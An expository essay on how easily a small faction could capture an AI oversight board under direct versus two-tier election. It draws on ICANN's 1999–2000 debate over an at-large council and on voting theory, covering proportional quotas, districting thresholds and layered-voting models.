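# How easily a small group can capture an AI oversight board under direct and two-tier election

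## What capture means and where the choice between one tier and two came from

An oversight board is a small group with authority to review, and sometimes overrule, what an organisation or an industry does. If the board answers to a membership, the members can elect the directors themselves or elect a council that then chooses the directors. A company, a government or an organised campaign might try to take control of the board with the support of only a small share of the members. How hard this is depends partly on which arrangement the founders picked, and people with long experience of elections have disagreed about which one is easier to take over.

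The choice between direct and two-tier election matters for AI oversight boards because the firms they supervise are few, rich and keenly interested in the outcome, while the people AI affects are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware that the boards exist. A captured board could approve what it should stop, and its approval would still carry the authority of an election. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, debated the same choice in 1999 and 2000, with a similarly lopsided electorate.

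### Four ways to fill a board

In a direct election, members vote for the directors themselves. ICANN settled on this method in March 2000 for five seats, one for each world region. In a two-tier election, also called an indirect election, members elect a council, which then chooses the directors. The Electoral College, which chooses the American president, is a familiar example. Under appointment, a founder or an outside authority names the directors, as ICANN's founders did with nine interim directors in October 1998. In a self-perpetuating body, the sitting members choose their successors, as the trustees of many private foundations do.

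Real boards mix these methods, and ICANN's used most of them. One of its 19 seats went to the president, whom the board selected. Three "supporting organisations", which brought together the companies and engineers concerned with addresses, protocols and domain names, filled nine. Appointed interim directors held the other nine until an "at-large" membership of individual internet users could choose their replacements, and the dispute was over how those users should choose them.

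### What counts as capture

In its 1998 policy paper on ICANN, the US government asked for a decision process that would guard against "capture by a self-interested faction". Early in 1999, ICANN's Membership Advisory Committee and Harvard's Berkman Center jointly studied the planned membership and defined capture broadly as "the exercise of power disproportionate to a group's stake".

That definition can't be used to identify capture until someone has decided how large each group's stake is, and the people the study consulted disagreed about that. James Fishkin, who thought it very important that a body represent the public, counted control by self-selected interested parties as capture in itself. He proposed drawing a random sample of the relevant population, educating its members on the issues and letting them decide. Elaine Kamarck added that a self-selected membership may suit an interest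 group but still be the wrong power base for a regulator. Fred Wertheimer doubted that activists speak even for the other members of their own organisations.

Many of the people already working on ICANN's affairs disagreed, because they thought their work and technical knowledge entitled them to a larger say. Organisations with money at stake could also argue that they had the strongest reason to keep the internet stable. On this view, an involved minority does not capture an organisation by outvoting an indifferent majority.

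Capture is best understood as control over a board that is out of proportion to a group's *legitimate* stake in the board's decisions. Suppose a thousand engineers attend every meeting and elect most of the directors, while millions of eligible users never register. Fishkin would call this capture, while the engineers would say they had simply participated. Counting votes can't settle the disagreement, so anyone who alleges capture has to explain what stake each group has in the decisions. The engineers' case is good where the decisions are purely technical, but it weakens as the decisions bind more people who never joined, as a regulator's decisions usually do.

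The study also listed who might attempt capture. Participants worried most about nations and corporations. A populous country could enrol its citizens and dictate their votes, and a company could pressure its employees and business partners. A supporting organisation already has three directors on the board, so it would need to win over fewer others than an outsider would. The sitting board might also entrench itself through innocuous-looking amendments, or through any power it had to name a nominating committee, the small group that screens candidates.

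Capture differs from fraud, although the two can blur. Fraud breaks the rules of an election, whereas a group can capture a board without breaking any. Registering invented voters is fraud. But a company may stay within the letter of the bylaws when it pays the membership fees of employees who agree to vote as it directs, or spins off subsidiaries to collect extra memberships. Fraud and capture also need different remedies. ICANN planned to post each new member a PIN at a physical address, which is a fair defence against invented voters but not against real employees who vote as directed.

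Capture can also be total, where one faction chooses every director up for selection, or partial, where it chooses only some of them. Even total capture of the nine at-large seats would have left a faction one vote short of a majority on a full board of 19, though absences could change that. Nine directors could still have blocked a change to ICANN's bylaws, which needed two-thirds of the board, or 13 votes, but five acting alone could not.

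Much of the later quarrel came from this difference of degree. Hans Kraaijenbrink, an ICANN director who favoured the council, told a public forum that capture meant one group gaining control, according to the Berkman Center's *Scribe's Notes* (2000), an informal record of the meeting. His opponents used the word for any faction winning more seats than it deserved. A safeguard that is adequate against total capture can look worthless to someone worried about two or three seats.

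### The 1999 plan and the law behind it

ICANN's first bylaws left the article on members blank. The joint study had raised the possibility of a large membership electing a smaller body to vote on candidates, mainly as a way to limit lawsuits. ICANN's *At-Large Membership Structure* (1999) records that the board asked its lawyers in May 1999 what the law implied for an election. Their answer contributed substantially to the creation of the council.

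ICANN was a California corporation, and a staff analysis of August 1999 explained the difficulty this caused (ICANN 1999). Under section 5056 of the state's corporations code, a "member" of a non-profit includes anyone who has the right, under a specific provision of its articles or bylaws, to vote for the election of a director. The staff called these people statutory members. By default, they can bring derivative suits, in which a member goes to court to enforce a right that belongs to the corporation. They can also inspect membership lists and accounts, challenge the validity of elections and vote to amend the bylaws, and five per cent of them can call a special meeting. A right to "designate or select" a director does not by itself make someone a statutory member, but California law did not define the difference between electing a director and selecting one.

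The staff reviewed the rights one at a time and found most of them harmless. Annual meetings, notices and proxies gave ICANN no good reason to avoid a statutory membership. Derivative suits were a good reason, because no bylaw could take away statutory members' right to bring them and the advisory committee expected people to abuse it. Election challenges and access to the membership list also gave ICANN some reason. In ICANN's *Staff Report* (1999), published on the same day, the staff also argued on grounds of fairness that individual users should have no greater powers than the companies and engineers in the supporting organisations, who could not sue as members.

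To avoid the statute, the staff suggested that the members might choose a governing council, which would then designate the directors. They thought this distance between individual members and the choice of directors was "probably essential" if the members were to remain non-statutory. But they had also described a simpler option, in which the board would create the membership by resolution and keep it out of the bylaws. They thought a court was more likely to accept this, though any later board could undo it. They warned that there was little precedent for either approach. Their legal reasoning therefore supported a council but did not show that ICANN had to have one.

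ICANN's board adopted the council at its meeting in Santiago, Chile, on 26 August 1999, without opposition according to the Berkman Center's *Scribe's Notes* from that meeting. Under the resolutions in ICANN's *At-Large Membership* (1999), the council could not exist until at least 5,000 people had become members. It would have at most 18 seats. Each of the five regions would elect one or two councillors, and the whole membership would elect the rest. The council would choose the nine at-large directors, starting with three picked by the first six councillors. The other twelve council seats and six board seats would be filled after a review.

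Critics distrusted the extra layer from the start. The journalist Nick Patience reported a suspicion that ICANN wanted to look like a member-led organisation while suppressing opposition to its policies. Joe Sims, ICANN's outside counsel, said that council members would have only the rights set out in the bylaws, such as selecting directors, and would have no right to bring derivative suits. Tamar Frankel, a law professor at Boston University who had followed ICANN from the beginning, was more forgiving. She thought a layer like this might be inevitable for an organisation whose decisions could touch every internet user. She believed that who volunteered to stand for the council would show whether it was a back door for some set of interests.

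### The case for each method

The organised objection came from two American public interest groups, Common Cause (which campaigned for open government) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They spent three months consulting participants and election experts, with money from the Markle Foundation. *ICANN's Global Elections* (Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues, 2000) reported that almost everyone they consulted was sceptical of the plan.

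In arguing for direct election, Berman and colleagues noted that few internet users had heard of ICANN, and said that fewer would join if they could only choose electors whose later votes they could not predict. A small electorate is easier to capture, so by this reasoning the council would increase the risk it was meant to reduce. They also objected that the council would lack accountability, because councillors had no obligation to say whom they would support and a small council could trade votes in private. Many in the community believed that this had already happened in the 21-member Names Council, which chose directors for the domain name supporting organisation. Berman and colleagues also warned that, depending on the voting rule, a faction with a majority on the council might fill every at-large seat. If ICANN insisted on a council, they wanted a way to bind its members, such as requiring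 each candidate to commit on the first ballot to a published slate of nine directors.

The evidence for all this was mostly opinion. No at-large election had yet taken place, and the account of the Names Council rested on what participants believed about it. ICANN opened registration on 23 February 2000, with the two-tier plan still in force, and by 9 March it had received about 6,000 applications, according to the Berkman Center's notes. This was early evidence to the contrary, since the prospect of an indirect vote had evidently not deterred the first few thousand applicants. But applying took little effort, and the applicants were hardly typical of the general public, as about 60 per cent of them held a domain name.

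Supporters of the council answered at the public forum in Cairo on 9 March 2000. They mainly argued that a deliberative body could keep out "fringe" candidates with no grounding in ICANN's work, and that without one, candidates would excite voters with promises that dragged a technical organisation into politics. Esther Dyson, who chaired the board, said she feared capture by people who did not know what they were doing. Unnamed sources later told eWeek that the board was afraid of "crazies" winning seats. But Dyson admitted she was unsure how much the two methods differed, and she liked the idea of a council partly because it could also do outreach and speak for users between elections.

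Other directors objected to the assumption that direct election was the democratic default. Amadeu Abril i Abril said that any kind of election could be fair or unfair, and that the critics' report was too centred on the United States. Mike Roberts, ICANN's president, noted that the United States itself surrounds its direct elections with elaborate checks and balances. Kraaijenbrink asked how a council of 18 people from different regions could be easier to capture than what the critics proposed. Jerry Berman, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave no figures in reply. He said that the answer depended on what capture meant, and that the board would be vulnerable until it gave more guidance on what the at-large membership should consist of.

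The two camps also disagreed about members' right to sue. ICANN's staff feared that derivative suits would drain a small organisation, since even a frivolous claim costs money to defend. Some critics considered the suits an essential check. If a faction seized the board, a member's power to take the directors to court would be among the few remedies left, so removing it to protect an honest board from harassment would also make a captured board harder to correct.

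### The reversal in Cairo

On 10 March 2000, the day after the forum, the board dropped the council. Its unanimous resolution, recorded in ICANN's *Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2000), provided for five at-large directors, one from each region, elected directly by that region's members by 1 November. The board would appoint a nominating committee to propose candidates, and members could add others by petition. A study of the whole at-large system would follow before anyone chose a permanent method.

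According to the minutes, one reason was that much of the public comment had favoured a nominating committee with a direct vote, which commenters thought likely to produce a better and more accountable board than the council would. Several directors added that other internet organisations used this method and had got good directors from it. Kraaijenbrink voted for the resolution but said the discussion had not persuaded him, according to the Berkman Center's *Scribe's Notes* (2000) for that day.

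The legal obstacle to a direct vote turned out to be weaker than it had seemed in August. Greg Crew, a director who had chaired much of the work on membership, reminded his colleagues that they had chosen the council partly to avoid disruption under California law, and asked whether a direct vote would revive that risk. The lawyers replied that the answer was not certain, but that ICANN should be able to hold a direct ballot and still keep its members non-statutory. By May, ICANN's *Special Meeting of the Board Preliminary Report* (2000) described the plan in exactly those terms. Members gained a direct vote but, if the lawyers were right, still could not bring derivative suits.

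The Cairo plan also kept a filter on candidates. Under the Santiago plan, members would have elected a council, which would then have done the screening. The Cairo plan instead had a committee appointed by the sitting board screen candidates before the members voted. The joint study had named this power as a means by which a board might capture its own organisation. The petition route was the safeguard against it, since members could put up a candidate whom the committee had passed over.

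The board also opened only five of the nine at-large seats to direct election, because it wanted to be sure that the at-large directors could not control its decisions by themselves. It filled the other four by extending the terms of interim directors, whom no member had elected, until late 2001. Sims defended the extension as a way to keep experienced people, and a board of 19, while the study ran. Abril i Abril moved to strike out the extension and lost, with two votes in favour, nine against and three abstentions.

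## How many votes a faction needs under each method

Hans Kraaijenbrink asked the critics in Cairo how a council could be easier to capture than a directly elected board. Simple arithmetic is enough to answer this question. The voting rule at each tier matters more than the number of tiers, and a council can make it easier for a faction to win every seat but harder to win just one.

A group would need ten of the 18 council seats to choose all nine at-large directors. Berman and colleagues wrote that it would need "only half the council seats", while under direct election it would have to win every race. Half the seats would only produce a nine-to-nine tie, and elsewhere their report correctly refers to a simple majority. In the first stage of ICANN's plan, four of the six councillors could choose all three directors.

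This assumes that the council would decide by majority vote, but ICANN had not yet specified the council's voting method. Some people expected it to copy the Names Council, which had used successive run-offs that let a simple majority choose all three of its board directors. ICANN's plan required at least one at-large director from each of the five regions. This rule would have limited which candidates a winning group could choose, but the group would still have chosen all nine directors.

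If the same members vote in all nine races and the most popular candidate wins each one, a faction with a majority wins all nine at once. The need to "win every race" creates nine separate obstacles only if different people vote in each race or the voting rule lets minorities win seats.

### Majority rule in a single electorate

Suppose 5,000 members vote, and each can support as many candidates as there are seats. If 2,501 of them support the same nine people, those nine fill the at-large seats. If members instead elect 18 councillors who choose the nine directors, the same 2,501 members can still decide the whole board, because they can elect every councillor.

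A faction may win without a majority. If its opponents split evenly between four slates, a faction with 30 per cent of the vote beats each slate's 17.5 per cent. This weakness affects direct and council elections equally, although a run-off would remove it.

Proportional voting among the councillors would not help once a single faction holds all 18 council seats, because there would be no minority on the council to protect.

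### Proportional voting and the Droop quota

Berman and colleagues wanted ICANN to use some form of proportional voting and listed the single transferable vote as one option. Each member ranks the candidates in order of preference. A candidate whose votes reach a set quota wins a seat, and any votes above the quota move to the next preferences on the ballots, usually at a fraction of their value. If no remaining candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots move to their next preferences. The count continues until all the seats are full.

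Most elections of this kind use the Droop quota, which in its simplest form is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats. For nine seats, the quota is a tenth of the votes. At most nine candidates can each hold more than a tenth, so anyone who does is certain of a seat. For one seat, the quota is half the votes, as in ordinary majority rule.

The same guarantee applies to a faction whose supporters all rank its candidates above everyone else's, in any order, because their surplus votes stay within the faction. With 5,000 votes and nine seats, the quota is 500, so a faction is sure to elect one director with 501 votes, five with 2,501 and all nine with 4,501. It might need slightly fewer if some of its opponents' ballots run out of preferences.

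Cumulative voting lets members give several votes to one candidate. A group that does this can win one of nine seats with just over a tenth of the vote, as under the single transferable vote. But a group that spreads its votes across too many candidates may win nothing. An organised faction can tell its supporters how to divide their votes, while unorganised voters can't easily coordinate theirs, which is a reason to prefer the single transferable vote for a board at risk of capture.

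If the members elect an 18-seat council by the single transferable vote, the quota falls to a nineteenth, so a faction with just over ten nineteenths of the vote, or 52.6 per cent, secures ten council seats. If the council then chooses the nine directors by majority vote, those ten councillors can choose all of them. In a direct proportional election, the same share secures only five directors, and a faction would need just over 90 per cent to be sure of all nine. If 5,000 votes are cast, a faction needs 4,501 to be sure of the whole board in a direct election, but only 2,632 when the council chooses.

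A faction needs 52.6 per cent of the vote to be sure of a council majority, rather than just over 50, because the council has an even number of seats, 18. With 51 per cent, it is sure of only nine seats. If the other 49 per cent vote together, they win the other nine and the council is deadlocked. With 19 seats, just over half the vote would be enough.

The first stage of ICANN's plan would have had a higher threshold, because it involved fewer seats. If all the members had elected the six councillors proportionally, a faction would have needed 57.1 per cent of the vote to be sure of four councillors, enough to choose all three directors. In a direct proportional election for three directors, a faction needs just over 75 per cent to win all three seats and just over 25 per cent to win one, compared with 10 per cent to win one when all nine seats are open together. This supports the complaint,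 which Berman and colleagues reported, that holding the election in stages would disadvantage minorities.

Making the council larger would not increase the share of the vote a faction needs for a majority. Under proportional election, a faction needs 51.4 per cent of the vote to take a council of 36 seats and 50.5 per cent to take one of 100, both slightly less than for 18 seats. Some of the people consulted suggested a larger council because a faction would have to win more contests. It would, but its only extra difficulty would be finding more candidates and keeping them loyal.

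Proportional voting at both tiers works much better because it stops a narrow majority from winning every seat on the board, which can happen when the council elects directors by majority vote. The quota for nine directors among 18 councillors is 1.8 votes, so two councillors can be sure of electing one director and ten can be sure of electing five. A faction with 52.6 per cent of the members' votes therefore ends up with about five directors, roughly as it would in a direct proportional election.

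### Councils elected from districts

Many organisations divide their members by region, country or type of interest instead of having them all vote in the same contest. ICANN, for example, planned to fill some of its council seats by region. If each district elects one councillor by majority vote, a faction needs only a bare majority of votes in a bare majority of districts to control the council, and it can ignore the districts it expects to lose.

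*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) gives an example with 15 voters in three districts of five. A faction needs three votes to win a district and two districts to win the council, so six votes are enough if three are in one district and three in another. In a direct vote, the faction would need eight votes for a majority.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. For *l* districts with *k* voters each, where both numbers are odd, the smallest winning share of the vote is:

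((*k* + 1) / 2*k*) × ((*l* + 1) / 2*l*)

Under two-tier election, the share of all votes a faction needs is the share needed to win a district multiplied by the share of districts needed. In the example, with three districts of five voters each, three fifths times two thirds gives two fifths, or six votes out of 15. As the numbers of districts and voters per district grow, each share approaches a half, and their product approaches a quarter. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) likewise puts the minimum at a quarter of the electorate when the districts are equal.

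The minimum also depends on how the founders divide the members. Böttcher and Kernell compare several ways of dividing 81 voters, among whom a faction would need 41 votes for a direct majority. With three districts of 27, or 27 districts of three, 28 votes are enough. With nine districts of nine, 25 are enough if the faction has five in each of five districts.

Multiplying out the formula shows why. A faction needs (*N* + *k* + *l* + 1)/4 votes, where *N* is the total number of voters. If *N* is fixed, this number is smallest when *k* and *l* are equal, because that minimises their sum. The difference is small when there are thousands of members. With 71 districts of 71 voters, a faction could win with 25.7 per cent of the vote, compared with 26.4 per cent in 19 districts of 263.

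A council of 18 has an even number of seats, so a faction needs ten districts for a majority, and the minimum share of the vote rises to 27.8 per cent. If six equal districts had each elected one councillor in ICANN's first stage, a faction with just over a third of the vote could have won four seats and used them to elect all three directors.

Adding more tiers lowers the minimum further. In the extreme case that Bartholdi and colleagues analyse, voters form groups of three, those groups form groups of three, and so on. Two out of three must agree at every level. With four levels, as few as 16 of 81 voters could overrule the rest.

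A faction can need even fewer votes when districts are unequal in size. Bartholdi and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters divided into three districts, two of which contain one voter each. Those two people can outvote the other 998. A similar imbalance can arise unintentionally when interest varies a lot between regions. Thirty-eight of the first 3,674 people who applied to join ICANN's at-large membership were from Africa, so 20 votes would have been a majority there.

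Direct elections can also use districts, as in the regional vote that ICANN eventually held, the subject of the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. If nine equal districts each elected a director, a well-placed faction could win five of them with 27.8 per cent of the vote, the same share it would need to win ten of 18 council districts. Districts therefore let a minority of voters win a majority of seats under either method. Opponents would still keep four directors in the direct election, whereas a faction with ten councillors could choose all nine by majority vote in the council.

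These minimum figures assume that the faction's votes fall in exactly the right places. A faction with badly placed votes could have almost three quarters of the total and still fail to win ten of the 18 districts. The figures don't measure how often votes fall in the right places by chance. But a faction that recruits new members can choose where to recruit them, so the minimums are more relevant to deliberate capture than to an ordinary election.

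### The thresholds compared

To win one, five or all of the nine directors, a faction needs slightly more than the share of the vote shown in the table. Where a method uses a council, it has 18 members. The figures for districts assume that the districts are large and equal, and that the faction's votes are spread across them in the way that helps it most. The other figures are high enough to guarantee the result however the opponents vote. All the figures assume that the faction's supporters vote together and that its councillors stay loyal.

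| How members vote | How the council chooses directors | One director | Five directors | All nine directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, winner-take-all | No council | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Directly, proportional | No council | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Directly, in nine districts | No council | 5.6% | 27.8% | 50% |
| For a council, winner-take-all | Either rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| For a council, proportional | Winner-take-all | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
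| For a council, proportional | Proportional | 10.5% | 52.6% | 89.5% |
| For a council, in 18 districts | Winner-take-all | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| For a council, in 18 districts | Proportional | 5.6% | 27.8% | 47.2% |

If a faction wants only five of the nine directors, adding a council barely changes the share of the vote it needs, provided the members vote in the same way. It needs about half the vote in a single electorate and a little over a quarter in well-chosen districts. The methods differ much more when a faction wants one director or all nine.

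### One seat or all of them

In a direct proportional election, each additional tenth of the vote brings roughly one more director. A faction with 11 per cent gets one, and a faction with 45 per cent gets four. If voters instead elect a council proportionally and the council chooses the directors by majority vote, the faction with 11 per cent is sure of two councillors and the faction with 45 per cent is sure of eight. Neither is sure of any directors, because the other councillors can outvote it on every seat. A faction needs 52.6 per cent of the vote to be sure of any directors, and it then gets all nine.

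A council that votes by majority can therefore block partial capture and make total capture easier. Blocking partial capture was an advantage for people who feared that a handful of "fringe" candidates would reach ICANN's board. Some of the people Berman and colleagues consulted objected to proportional voting because they likewise worried that it would seat directors whose views had little support and who might push ICANN beyond its technical role.

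However, this protection depends on the other councillors voting together. A faction with eight councillors needs only two allies to choose every director, and it could offer them one or two board seats in return. If two rival blocs held nine and eight seats, the one remaining councillor could deadlock the council or give the larger bloc its majority. A group that could never win a majority of the members' votes might still gain a director by bargaining.

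Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a few directors can do. On ICANN's 19-member board, one hostile director could object and vote but could not decide anything alone. Seven could block a change to the bylaws, which needed 13 votes. A faction would need just over 70 per cent of the vote to be sure of seven directors in a direct proportional election for nine seats. If voters instead elected a council proportionally and the council chose the directors by majority, the faction would need only 52.6 per cent of the vote and would win all nine seats.

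Five directors control ordinary decisions on a board of nine, and a faction with 53 per cent of the vote would have that control under either method. A council that chooses by majority can give the faction the other four seats as well, whereas direct proportional voting gives them to its opponents, who can read the board's papers, question its decisions and warn the members. A board meant to oversee powerful companies would lose a great deal without those opponents. On the arithmetic alone, a council that chooses by majority therefore looks like a poor choice for such a board, unless a single hostile director could do serious damage, for instance by leaking confidential information.

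### When few members vote

These thresholds are shares of the votes cast, so the number of votes a faction needs falls in proportion to turnout. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 members and 5,000 of them vote. In a direct proportional election, a faction needs 501 votes, or about 0.5 per cent of the membership, to be sure of one director. To win all nine, it needs 4,501 votes, or 4.5 per cent of the membership. If a proportionally elected council chooses the directors by majority, the faction needs 2,632 votes to win all nine. If the council is elected from 18 districts instead, as few as about 1,400 votes could be enough.

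ICANN's plan set a minimum of only 5,000 members, though millions of people were eligible, and Berman and colleagues considered it highly vulnerable to capture for that reason. Their concern applied equally to direct and indirect elections, since a large company could find a few thousand votes among its own employees.

A faction that recruits new voters needs more supporters than the figures above, because each recruit also adds to the total number of voters. Against 5,000 independent voters who all oppose it, a faction would need 556 recruits to be sure of one director in a direct proportional election, and 45,001 to be sure of all nine. With a proportional council that chooses directors by majority, it would need 5,556 recruits to be sure of all nine. Direct proportional voting therefore requires about eight times as many recruits for full control. When the faction's supporters were already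 among the 5,000 voters, it required less than twice as many supporters.

The comparison changes if the council itself discourages people from voting, as Berman and colleagues expected. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), an experimental study of turnout, notes that voting in two tiers is a more complicated decision because voters have to consider both their influence within their own group and the group's influence on the final result. If a council cut turnout from 5,000 to 2,500, a faction could guarantee itself all nine directors with 1,316 votes. That is about half the votes it would need to guarantee five directors in a direct proportional election with 5,000 voters.

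Turnout would have to fall much further to cancel the council's protection against partial capture. With 5,000 votes cast, a faction needs 501 to win a single director in a direct proportional election. Turnout in the council election would have to drop to about 950 before a faction could win ten council seats with the same number of votes. A modest fall in turnout makes total capture even easier, but it leaves a small faction with little hope of winning a director on its own.

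Where councillors represent districts, the number of votes a faction needs also depends on which members don't vote. A district keeps its council seat however few people vote there, so a faction needs fewer votes to win a seat where turnout is low. Böttcher and Kernell describe an election in which three people vote in each of two districts and five vote in a third. A faction could win a majority on the council with two votes in each of the first two districts, which is four of the 11 votes cast.

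But districts also limit what a faction can gain by turning out many voters in one place. If a company persuades thousands of employees in the same district to vote, they can elect only one councillor, whereas in a single electorate their votes could decide the whole election.

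## What the theory of layered voting shows

A faction with little more than a quarter of the vote can win a council elected from districts, but only if its supporters are in exactly the right places. It can guarantee a win if it chooses where to put them. If supporters are spread across the districts by chance, a faction well short of half the vote almost never wins, with or without a council.

### Supporters spread by chance

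Mathematicians usually start from the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each votes independently with the same probability of choosing correctly. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above a half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below a half.

Böttcher and Kernell applied this model to voting in layers. For a board at risk of capture, "the correct outcome" can stand for "the faction loses", and a voter's chance of being right becomes the chance that he or she opposes the faction. Call this chance *p*. In a group of three, the majority opposes the faction with probability

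*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three oppose it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Substituting the group's result for *p* in the same formula gives the probability for the council's decision, and each further layer repeats this step. For a group of any odd size *k*, the probability is the sum of C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ over every majority size *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *k*.

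If nine voters each have a 60 per cent chance of opposing the faction, a direct vote defeats it 73.3 per cent of the time. If they instead vote in three groups of three, each group has a 64.8 per cent chance of electing a councillor who opposes the faction, and the three councillors then defeat it 71.6 per cent of the time. The two-tier election therefore raises the faction's chance of winning from 26.7 to 28.4 per cent.

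Serge Galam, a physicist who models politics with the tools of statistical physics, counted the arrangements that produce this gap in *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying* (2016). Four supporters among nine voters always lose a direct vote, but they win the council in 27 of their 126 possible arrangements, those that put two supporters in each of two groups. By symmetry, a faction with five supporters would always win a direct vote but loses the council in 27 of its 126 arrangements. At 40 per cent support, the faction wins the council with four supporters 5.4 per cent of the time and loses it with five only 3.6 per cent of the time, because it ends up with four supporters more often than five.

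Böttcher and Kernell proved that direct voting reaches the correct outcome more often than voting with any number of layers, whenever each voter's chance of being right is above a half and below one. Below a half the result reverses, so layers help whichever side is weaker. If most voters favour the faction, a council gives the faction's opponents a slightly better chance.

The gap in accuracy between direct and two-tier voting is widest when the number of groups equals the size of each group. This division also minimises the share of voters needed to win. With 2,025 voters, for instance, the least accurate arrangement is 45 groups of 45. Böttcher and Kernell proved the accuracy result only for large electorates, but their calculations for small ones follow the same pattern.

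In an organisation with thousands of voters, direct and two-tier elections give noticeably different results only in close contests. Suppose about 5,000 people vote and each has a 49 per cent chance of supporting the faction. The faction wins a direct vote about 8 per cent of the time. It wins a two-tier vote about 13 per cent of the time with 19 districts of 263 voters each, and nearly as often with 71 districts of 71 voters each. At 45 per cent support, its chance of winning is below one in a million under either method.

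In some of Galam's earlier results, the number of voters protects the majority and the layers slightly weaken that protection, although the layers seem to provide it. *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (Galam, 2005) describes a model in which members vote in random groups of three, their representatives form new groups of three, and so on to the top. A party with 45 per cent support at the bottom holds 42 per cent of the first level of representatives, 39 per cent of the next and almost none by the eighth. But each extra level triples the number of voters needed at the bottom, so eight levels need 6,561. A direct vote among that many people would defeat a 45 per cent minority just as reliably.

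### Where the jury model stops fitting

It is reasonable to treat the faction's defeat as the correct outcome when the faction is small and its aims conflict with the board's purpose. This makes less sense when the faction has a legitimate claim to win. If 60 per cent of the members honestly support a campaign and it loses because of how they were divided, its defeat has not prevented a capture.

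The jury model also assumes that everyone wants the same result and that some people make mistakes. Members of a faction want a different result and vote together on purpose. Böttcher and Kernell recognise this difference and suggest that when voters want different results, drawing boundaries to favour one party may be easier if the number of groups is close to the number of people in each.

Finally, the model has only two results, winning and losing. It can describe a council that fills every board seat by majority vote, but not a faction that wants one or two seats, the case in which such a council offers the most protection.

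### Supporters placed on purpose

In Galam's hierarchy of three-member groups, four deliberately placed supporters out of nine win the top position no matter how the other five vote. With three layers, eight out of 27 are enough if the faction has two members in each of two groups within each of two larger blocks.

Eight supporters among 27 voters would seldom win by accident. There are about 2.2 million ways to place them, and they win in 2,187, or roughly 0.1 per cent. Galam's figure is lower, at most 0.016 per cent, because it includes the chance that a random draw produces exactly eight supporters. A faction that controls where its eight supporters are placed can guarantee a win without breaking any voting rule.

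Galam thinks nobody could identify such a scheme while it was under way, because there are too many winning arrangements to check. With 125 voters in three layers of fives, a faction using the fewest supporters possible has ten trillion, and a larger minority has many more. Any of the faction's ordinary supporters scattered among the other groups would also help to hide the pattern without knowing there was a plan.

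His argument is weaker for an organisation that publishes results by district. In the example with 19 districts of 263, the plan that needs the fewest supporters puts 132 in each of ten districts and none in the other nine. If the same supporters were spread at random, each district would have about 70 and rarely more than 90, so anyone who looked at the results would notice the difference. But intent would be hard to prove, because opinion often varies by region for innocent reasons, and the faction could say that it was simply more popular in those ten districts.

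Galam's model also draws its bottom voters at random from the population, so a faction would first have to interfere with the draw. A membership organisation that anyone can join lacks that protection. Galam admits that the model is exaggerated in many respects and says he wanted to show what is formally possible.

### Small blocs among undecided voters

Computer scientists studying a different problem reached a more favourable view of layers. In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) asked how a group can agree on a random yes or no when some participants cheat. Each honest participant announces the result of a coin toss, and a fixed rule combines the announcements into one answer. The cheats work together and choose their announcements after seeing everyone else's.

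According to Dodis's *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (2006), simple majority withstands a coalition of roughly √*n* out of *n* participants. When *n* people toss coins, the margin between heads and tails is usually around √*n*, so a coalition much larger than that can nearly always overturn the result. Ben-Or and Linial found considerably more robust schemes. The best known takes majority votes in groups of three, repeated over many layers, and withstands coalitions of up to about *n*⁰·⁶³.

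In a group of three, one person's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time if they vote by coin toss. That vote changes the final result only if the other two votes also split at every layer above. With 729 voters and six layers, each voter has a one in 64 chance, or 1.6 per cent, of deciding the result. In a direct vote among the same 729 people, the chance is about 3 per cent.

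A small bloc also has less influence in a layered vote than in a direct one. Without interference, each answer comes up half the time. A bloc of 27 among the 729 voters can get the answer it wants about 85 per cent of the time in a direct vote, but only 71 per cent of the time in the layered vote, even with the best possible placement of its members.

A bloc of 64 is practically certain to succeed under either method. Sixty-four is also the smallest number that can control Galam's hierarchy of 729 voters, and it equals 729⁰·⁶³. Ben-Or and Linial's favourable result and Galam's alarming one therefore describe the same structure, and they differ because of how everyone else votes. If the other 665 people each have a 60 per cent chance of opposing the bloc, 64 well-placed members still win the layered vote every time but win a direct vote less than 1 per cent of the time.

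Repeated layers of voting make it harder for a small bloc to tip an evenly balanced vote, but much easier for a well-placed bloc to overrule a clear majority. The greater danger for an oversight board depends on how much the voters know. If they have never heard of the candidates, they may vote almost at random, which gives a small, disciplined bloc a great deal of influence in a direct election. If they recognise the bloc and dislike it, a direct election is safer.

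A real two-tier election would gain only part of the benefit. If the 729 voters form 27 groups of 27, one voter is decisive 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in a direct vote and 1.6 per cent with six layers. Layered voting is also less accurate in the jury model because single votes are decisive less often. Böttcher and Kernell's proof relies on the Banzhaf number, which measures how often single votes are decisive when everyone else tosses a coin. Reducing the effect of each vote limits the damage a small bloc can do, but it also gives a sensible majority less control over the result.

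Whatever the counting rule, half the participants can always force at least one of the two answers, according to Dodis. Ajtai and Linial showed that, with *n* participants, some rules withstand coalitions of about *n*/(log *n*)², far larger than those simple majority withstands, as *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) recounts. But *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) proves that under every rule with a single round of voting and a yes-or-no result, some coalition of around *n*/√(log *n*) participants can force one of the two results almost every time. The proof covers ballots with any fixed number of options, so adding options would not remove this weakness.

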